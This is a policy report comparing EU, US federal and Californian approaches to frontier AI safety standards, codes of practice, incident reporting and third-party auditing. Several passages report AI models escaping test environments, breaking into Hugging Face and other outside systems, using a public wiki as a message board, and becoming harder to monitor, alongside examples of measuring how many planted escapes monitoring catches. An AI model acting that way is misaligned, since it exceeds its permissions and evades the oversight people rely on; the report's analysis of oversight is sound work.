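Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" when suitable harmonised standards are unavailable. These are technical requirements that the Commission issues itself, and following them gives the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write any, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if JTC 21 delivered inadequate standards. Five months later, the preamble to the Omnibus gave the late availability of common specifications as one reason for postponing the rules.

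The Commission had some good reasons for waiting. Companies and experts might put less effort into JTC 21 if they expected officials to replace its work. Officials would also face the same gaps in the science and have fewer specialists. About a dozen of them reviewed the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission considers this proof that it has the expertise for the final review. But judging whether a test is reproducible is much easier than developing a reproducible test.

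The questions that JTC 21 is least likely to settle often require the least new technical work. One example is how many honest claimants a benefits office may wrongly accuse for each fraud it detects. A common specification could set that limit for benefit fraud alone and refer to JTC 21's method for measuring it. The Commission, which answers to the European Parliament, could publish its reasons for choosing that number.

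The October reform proposal would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. Those deadlines would be stronger if missing one triggered an automatic fallback. For example, if the committee had not delivered an accuracy standard a year before the rules apply, the Commission would have to publish a draft specification and invite comments. For sensitive uses, that deadline would have been December 2, 2026.

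## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

While JTC 21 struggled with its standards for high-risk systems, the EU used a quicker method for large language models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, and they finished it in just over nine months. Most leading Western developers have signed it. The code specifies which risks a provider must assess, whom it must inform and how quickly, but mostly lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

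### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Act required a code to be ready by May 2, 2025. In July 2024 the AI Office invited organisations to take part, and it chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest, as the European Commission explains. It looked for expertise, experience, independence, and geographical and gender diversity, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

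Thirteen experts wrote the code, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, published as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio are university researchers. But Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, is a former member of the European Parliament, and Markus Anderljung came from a think tank.

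Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on September 30, 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). IEU Monitoring's *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reports that a consultation had already drawn almost 430 submissions. Participants joined four working groups, where they could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing. Model providers also had special workshops with the chairs at every stage, according to the European Commission.

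Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) records three drafts of the code, from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline, but the code still took about half as long as ETSI's security standard. It was easier to approve because national standards bodies did not have to vote on it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, only had to confirm that it was adequate.

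### How the text changed

The European Commission says the chairs based the first draft on the consultation and a workshop with model providers. It says they focused in the second draft on clarifying the text, adding detail and making the duties proportionate, for example to a provider's size.

The third draft caused the most serious dispute. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final chapter partly addressed their complaint. Providers must consider such risks when they list the dangers their models could pose, but they decide whether any of them is serious enough to assess further.

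The code's protection for employees became weaker between the third draft and the final version. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The final version lists non-retaliation only as one of several signs of a healthy risk culture. EU law already protects many whistleblowers, and the AI Office has since opened a secure channel for them, so the practical loss may be small.

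Shortly before the code's publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, then rejected the finished code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission did not pause the rules for general-purpose models, and their providers' duties began on schedule in August 2025.

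The code also requires providers to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models. Providers must not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing personal data and giving the company time to respond. This protection is close to the one in the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, but it covers only evaluators the provider has accepted.

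### The safety and security chapter, step by step

The chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The Commission can also designate other models.

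Each provider first writes a framework describing how it will assess and limit risks, and reviews it at least once a year. The provider must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must then describe how each harm could happen and test whether the model could cause it.

The tests must be at least "state of the art", and testers must try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. A provider that ran only old attacks from a public list would probably not meet these requirements. Methods can include benchmarks, attacks by skilled testers, and experiments comparing what people can do with and without the model.

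The provider next compares the results with "risk tiers", levels of capability it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can currently do. The provider must also leave a safety margin for errors and uncertainty. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding, for instance by training the model to refuse, filtering its output or restricting who can use it. Separate security measures protect the model from theft.

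| Step | What the code requires | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Four risks always, plus a process for finding others | Which other risks count as systemic |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests that bring out the model's full abilities | The tests and the number of trials |
| Acceptance | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie, how big the margin is and what is acceptable |
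| Mitigations | Safeguards that hold up against deliberate attacks | The safeguards and the rate at which attacks may succeed |
| External assessment | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| Incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Little, apart from judging whether the model was involved |

A provider can skip external assessment of a risk if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified assessor, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Providers could use this second exception fairly often, because few organisations can test for bioweapons risks and nobody accredits them.

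The provider normally has to send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, explaining its tests, its safeguards and why it decided to release the model. The public gets at most a summary of this report. The provider generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

Even the organisational duties need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published 15 months after the code, covers who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and independently check its risks. It provides a detailed checklist because this part of the commitment most needed clarifying.

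### One risk from start to finish

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might break into computer networks without human help. Cyberattacks are one of the four compulsory risks, so the company has to assess this risk. It builds 40 simulated company networks and decides that a model that can break into 50% of such networks would reach its "dangerous" tier. It adds a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it will treat a model that breaks into 40% or more as having reached the tier.

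The model breaks into 14 of the 40, or 35%, and the company concludes that ordinary safeguards are enough. But with only 40 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 21% to 52%, so the model may already be above the threshold. The AI Office could argue that a ten-point margin is too small given this uncertainty, but the code contains no figure that the company failed to meet. A competitor that set its threshold at 70%, with the same margin, could accept a model that broke into 22 of the 40.

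External evaluators then give the model better tools, and it breaks into 19 networks (47.5%). The company must now apply its framework's safeguards for the dangerous tier. It limits access to vetted security firms, monitors their accounts and strengthens its defences against theft of the model. Testers get around the safeguards in 2% of attempts. The company must justify accepting that rate, and again the code sets no maximum.

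Suppose a customer's agent breaks into a real company after the model's release. If this is a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The deadline for the first report would be two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. An inspector could check whether the provider met these deadlines by comparing dates, but would need expert judgement to decide whether 50% was a sensible threshold.

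### Who signed, and what a signature changes

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, and no major Chinese developer appears on the list.

The duties in the Act bind all of these companies. Signatories can follow the code to show that they meet those duties. The Commission says this gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Meta has to show that it complies in some other adequate way, and so does xAI for transparency and copyright. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

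Signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards can provide, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. But a dispute with a signatory starts from the commitments published in the code, whereas the AI Office and Meta would first have to argue about which measures are adequate. Meta's refusal to sign may therefore bring it more legal uncertainty than signing would have.

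### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have another year. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and false or incomplete answers can also lead to fines. A regulation that took effect on August 10 sets out how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

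The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and uses its formal powers only when those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had given the European Parliament similar figures and said that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget, which would bring the two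 teams to 110 if all of them joined those teams. The Swiss organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The Office also has some outside help. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

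The first formal information requests went out on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The letters went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the Office, so they reveal little about how the Office was treating the largest developers.

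In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and how each company had changed its safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

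*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that there is disagreement over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code requires signatories to manage risks during development as well as after release, so both companies promised to control this kind of danger. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the exemption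 applies, the Commission may be unable to enforce some of the code's most important promises.

The public also can't see whether companies meet the code's deadlines. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. According to Cornelißen, a spokesman declined to say when the report arrived. The AI Office could publish the dates of such reports without revealing trade secrets.

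Four months is too short to call the Office timid, especially since it has already moved from general questions to particular incidents. But it has relied on what the companies tell it. Several civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as their test results.

### Did the experts have the authority, and did companies weaken the text?

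Critics can object that nobody elected the 13 experts, and that even members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act could only write a letter when they disliked a draft. Defenders can reply that Parliament and the member states' governments provided for a code in the Act, and that the Commission and the AI Board approved the result. The chairs also stressed that anyone in the process could comment, and invited written feedback on each draft. These steps give the code a better claim to public authority than a text from a private standards committee, although a chance to comment is weaker than a vote.

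The experts mostly left providers to decide how much danger the public should accept, which weakens the objection. The company that sets the 50% threshold in the invented example has even less claim to speak for the public than a professor appointed by the Commission, and it profits from the release.

The second objection is that companies weakened the text. They had private workshops with the chairs throughout, while the European Commission, when it published the third draft, mentioned plans to invite civil society organisations to further discussions. The changes on fundamental rights and retaliation favoured companies. The drafters wrote that they were clarifying the text and keeping duties proportionate, and that each draft reflected views from the working groups as well as the provider workshops. They also have a legal argument for the change on fundamental rights, because the Act defines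 a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler system can discriminate against job applicants.

The published drafts show what changed but not whose comments caused it, so the charge is plausible but unproved. The third draft already let providers set their own risk tiers, so that freedom is hard to blame on lobbying in the final months. It may also reflect a lack of knowledge. In 2025 nobody had good evidence on how many simulated break-ins make a model too dangerous to release, and an arbitrary number could have done harm. But the experts could have limited the uncertainty allowed in test results, for example by requiring a minimum confidence level, without answering that question.

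### Replacing or revising the code

Providers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026. If it did so now, and the work moved at the average pace of European standards, the standard would be ready in late 2032, so the code will probably govern several more generations of models.

The code can change faster than a standard. The AI Office is responsible under the AI Act for encouraging and facilitating revisions, and no national standards body has to approve them. Between revisions, a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office works to apply the code consistently. Companies should take part in that work, but outside experts need a similar role if the taskforce's interpretations will determine what the code means in practice.

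The code may already need revision. It gives external evaluators access to a model's written reasoning where it is available, but evaluators will learn less from it if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Office is also well placed to address the missing thresholds. It receives every signatory's framework, so it can see where each company sets its tiers for the same risk and how large a margin it leaves. It could publish a comparison without naming the companies, ask the scientific panel which threshold the evidence supports, and propose a common minimum for cyberattacks in the next version of the code.

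## Standards written by the companies: the White House Accord and California's SB 53

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but in September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted a much shorter set of safety promises for American developers. Six companies and President Trump signed it on September 29. Exactly a year earlier, California's governor had signed SB 53, which also lets developers write their own safety rules but requires them to publish and follow those rules. SB 53 has some legal force, unlike the companies' promises, but both let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

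### What the six companies promised

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its most advanced models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from both.

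This is a management system, like the one in ISO/IEC 42001. The promise about hacking comes closest to a requirement on the models themselves, but the Accord sets no test and no maximum number of failures. The promise is clearly a response to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases, and Meta had also disclosed an incident.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text states that its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories and the administration already disagree about how much the Accord settles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in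 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord was written in about a week. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president and then with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) takes this account from Semafor and Politico. Their sources are anonymous, and two of them said administration officials also helped shape the text. A week left no time for a public consultation like the one that preceded the EU's code.

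Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are unclear, but a general dislike of outside commitments is unlikely to be one, because both companies signed the whole EU code, which is much more demanding. No European company signed the Accord or was asked to.

### The task force and its powers

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials on it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries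 are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The head of CAISI, the government's testing institute, is not among the four leaders.

Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority and no budget. It therefore has no legal power of its own to make a company hire an auditor, hand over an audit or pay a fine. Some of its members have such powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC can demand documents and sue companies for deceiving customers. It is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit model evaluator METR over agents that escaped their test environments.

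The FTC could indirectly enforce the Accord to some extent. If a company falsely advertised that an outside auditor checks its models, the agency might treat the claim as deceptive. But this would only punish dishonesty about the promise, and an honest company could still promise very little. Ferguson is also in an awkward position, because he is investigating two of the companies that the force is supposed to work with.

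The force's independence from the companies is also questionable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the Accord for OpenAI. In 2025 he and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nothing shows that the money affected the Accord, but a force that answers only to the president and his staff is a weak safeguard against favours to a donor's company.

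On October 15 the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, describes its three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. Counted from the charter's adoption, that period ends in mid-February 2027, after every date the companies have now agreed to.

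### Auditors first, standards later

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but officials from the task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* both report the deadlines based on a White House statement.

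| Deadline | What each company agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and its power to stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | What the controls must achieve |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they are |
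| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

An auditor who starts work on December 31 could wait a month for the standards. In the meantime, the auditor can check some facts without a standard, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. Mascellino reports that Anthropic's models got into outside systems after reaching the internet from evaluation environments, so this check could have prevented those incidents.

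The auditor can also test a company against promises it has already published. In August 2025, for example, xAI said that its deployed systems should answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted" queries, meaning requests for dangerous help. If a system answered none of 59 independent queries, the auditor could rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, using the same method as for the invented dosage standard. The result would depend heavily on who chose the queries and how hard they tried to get around the refusals.

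Without a standard, an auditor can measure a control but has no agreed basis for passing or failing it. If each company writes its own standard, the verdicts will be hard to compare. Suppose an auditor has agents at each of two companies attempt 200 escapes from a test environment, and each company's monitoring system catches 150, or 75%. If the first company's standard requires 90% and the second's requires 60%, the first company fails and the second passes. A customer who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the second company was safer, although the two systems performed identically.

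The order of the deadlines creates another problem, because a company can measure its performance before it sets its standard. A company that learns in January that its monitoring catches 75% of escapes could set its minimum at 70% and pass. Early measurements could also help by showing a company that its planned standard is unrealistic or that its monitoring is worse than it believed. The simplest protection would be to publish the standard before the audit and the measured rate with the verdict. None of the Accord's four commitments requires either. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, and nobody yet accredits auditors for this work.

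Companies seem to keep such promises unevenly. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only 53%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure disclosure, so some companies may have done more than outsiders could see. The Accord improves on the 2023 promises by setting dates, so the public can at least ask on January 1 whether each company has hired an auditor.

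### What SB 53 requires

California's law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies. The vetoed SB 1047 used the same computing threshold.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework explains how the company:

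- decides which capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident
- chooses safeguards and decides whether they are adequate for release
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased models from theft
- manages the risks of using its models internally.

The company reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also publishes a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

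The law requires the framework to describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't require companies to follow any particular standard, so a developer can satisfy this part by describing a rather loose approach. "Industry consensus" can also come from the companies the law regulates. Companies must describe their use of outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them, as it did with the audits in its bill on companion chatbots.

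Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover, while EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or losing a customer than about the Californian penalty.

SB 53 and the Accord could work well together. The Accord promises an auditor but no published standard. The framework that SB 53 requires companies to publish could serve as that standard, since the law doesn't itself require an auditor. A company could tell its new auditor to check whether it has followed its framework and then publish the result. The auditor could begin on December 31, because companies covered by the law should already have a framework.

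### A first dispute and a gap in incident reporting

An early test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

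Whoever was right, the company's opponent had to argue about the meaning of a text that the company wrote, can interpret first and can amend. The law may encourage companies to write vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

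SB 53's reporting rules are narrower than they seem. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and most other harms count only if they reach the catastrophic level. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 probably met neither condition. They could still count if a model deceived its developer to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the developer is the first to judge that. The EU code, by comparison, requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt.

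The Office's first public summary of incidents is due in 2027. It will be anonymised, so it should show roughly how many incidents developers reported but not which companies had them.

### How far two companies' thresholds differ

In early 2025, before SB 53 existed, OpenAI and Meta each published a framework with thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices with basic technical training "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

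Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its top risk level, "Critical", which covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. The "High" level covers models that significantly help an attacker but do not make the attack possible. Meta would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk.

Suppose a new model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, but a competitor's released model can already do the same. Under OpenAI's framework, the competitor's model doesn't affect the capability level, because the baseline is 2021. Meta could argue that its model is not "Critical" because it isn't the only one that enables this. Meta might still classify the model as "High" and withhold it, so its framework isn't more lenient in every case. But the two companies define "High" differently, so an auditor's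 finding of "below High" would mean something different for each.

The frameworks also covered different dangers. Meta's framework dealt with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI's also covered AI that speeds up its own development. Neither company had to justify its choice to a regulator.

Competition can weaken even a well-drafted threshold. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The company can reasonably argue that its caution achieves little if a dangerous model is already on sale. But if several companies adopted similar clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules. A common legal minimum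 would limit how far they could go.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies have already tried to agree on common practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Four of these six later signed the Accord. Nvidia and xAI also signed but were not Forum members in 2024, so neither group included all the main American companies.

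The Forum brings together staff who work on the same technical problems and publishes reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and using outside assessors. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Gray Swan's competition showed that the developer of a weak model doesn't see attacks that worked on its competitors' models. The agreement could help with this problem, but the benefits go mainly to members.

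The Forum's 2025 report on thresholds compares ways of setting them but doesn't set one that every member must use. Companies may hesitate to go further because competitors that jointly decide when to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. A government could reduce that risk by convening the discussion or setting the limit itself. The members also fund the Forum, which can't fine a company that ignores its advice. It is well suited to agreeing on how to measure a danger, but much less suited to deciding how much of it the public should accept.

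### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal law could override SB 53 entirely. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. The White House (2026) then released proposals for a National Policy Framework for AI, but Congress had not enacted them by July. The discussion draft that Obernolte released in June would also override many state laws.

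An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Developers can fairly argue that they should not have to meet 50 different versions of the same duty, though the two laws are close enough that a company could satisfy both with much the same documents.

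The Accord could influence this debate, because Congress could write its four layers into law and override the states in the same bill. On the day of the signing, the vice president emphasised that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Such a bill would give the country compulsory audits but could remove the duty to publish a framework, which is the main way for outsiders to find out what the auditors are checking. Any such bill should require both the audits and the published framework.

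### Are companies the right authors?

The usual arguments for private standards, knowledge and speed, apply especially to developers. Developers see failed safety tests, near misses and how models behave before release, and they can change a rule within days when a model behaves unexpectedly. Nobody knows the right threshold for many of the risks, so it may be useful for companies to try different ones before a government makes one compulsory.

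Knowledge is the best of these arguments, but a company may not act on what it knows. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees understood the danger, and people with other priorities overruled them. A company that sets a stricter threshold may delay its product and lose money, while many of the people the threshold would protect are not its customers. The Accord's board committee is meant to correct for this, but directors also have a duty to the company's shareholders.

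The public seems unconvinced that companies can manage the conflict alone. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* calls for "independent safety standards and rigorous oversight". The poll is a reason to let someone other than the companies choose a threshold, though it can't show where the threshold should be.

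Speed is less of an advantage than it first appears, because the companies agreed on the Accord in a week by leaving out the difficult parts. Two months later they had agreed on dates but had not yet produced the standards. Experiments are useful only if somebody can compare the results. California could make that possible without choosing any thresholds, by requiring every framework to include a few of the same measurements, such as the share of planted escapes that the company's monitoring catches. After a year or two, the state would know what careful developers can achieve and could make that level the minimum for the rest.

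## Proposals for accredited independent verifiers

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until December 31 to hire external auditors, but no public body decides who is competent to audit them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and could gain from stricter rules. Three American nonprofits have proposed answers. Fathom, a think tank, wants governments to license competing verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors to companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed four increasingly thorough levels of audit.

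### When a company picks and pays its auditor

An auditor that wants a company to renew its contract has a reason to overlook problems. Being able to choose the auditor helps the company even if every auditor is honest. Suppose four auditors use different tests, and each independently has a 30% chance of passing a borderline model. A company that can try all four and publish only a favourable verdict has a 76% chance of getting at least one.

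AVERI's paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, points out that even if bonuses for good results are forbidden, an auditor may still believe that future work, or access to the next model, depends on favourable findings. An evaluator that takes no money from developers could therefore still fear losing access. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) also describes one kind of assessment that companies use more to add expertise or capacity during busy periods of testing than to evaluate safety claims.

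Personal ties can raise doubts too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said he joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. In such a small field, disclosing these ties seems better than disqualifying everyone who has them.

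A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, shows how unreliable company-paid audits can be (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The trial covered 473 factories, about half of which kept this system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

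Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to language models, but the size of the effect may not. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. A second laboratory could repeat a test of whether a model gives dangerous dosage answers, much as Gujarat's inspectors repeated pollution readings, but a judgement that a company's safety decisions are sound would be much harder to repeat. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding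 it, while most of the risks in an AI audit have no legal limit and no regulator to enforce one.

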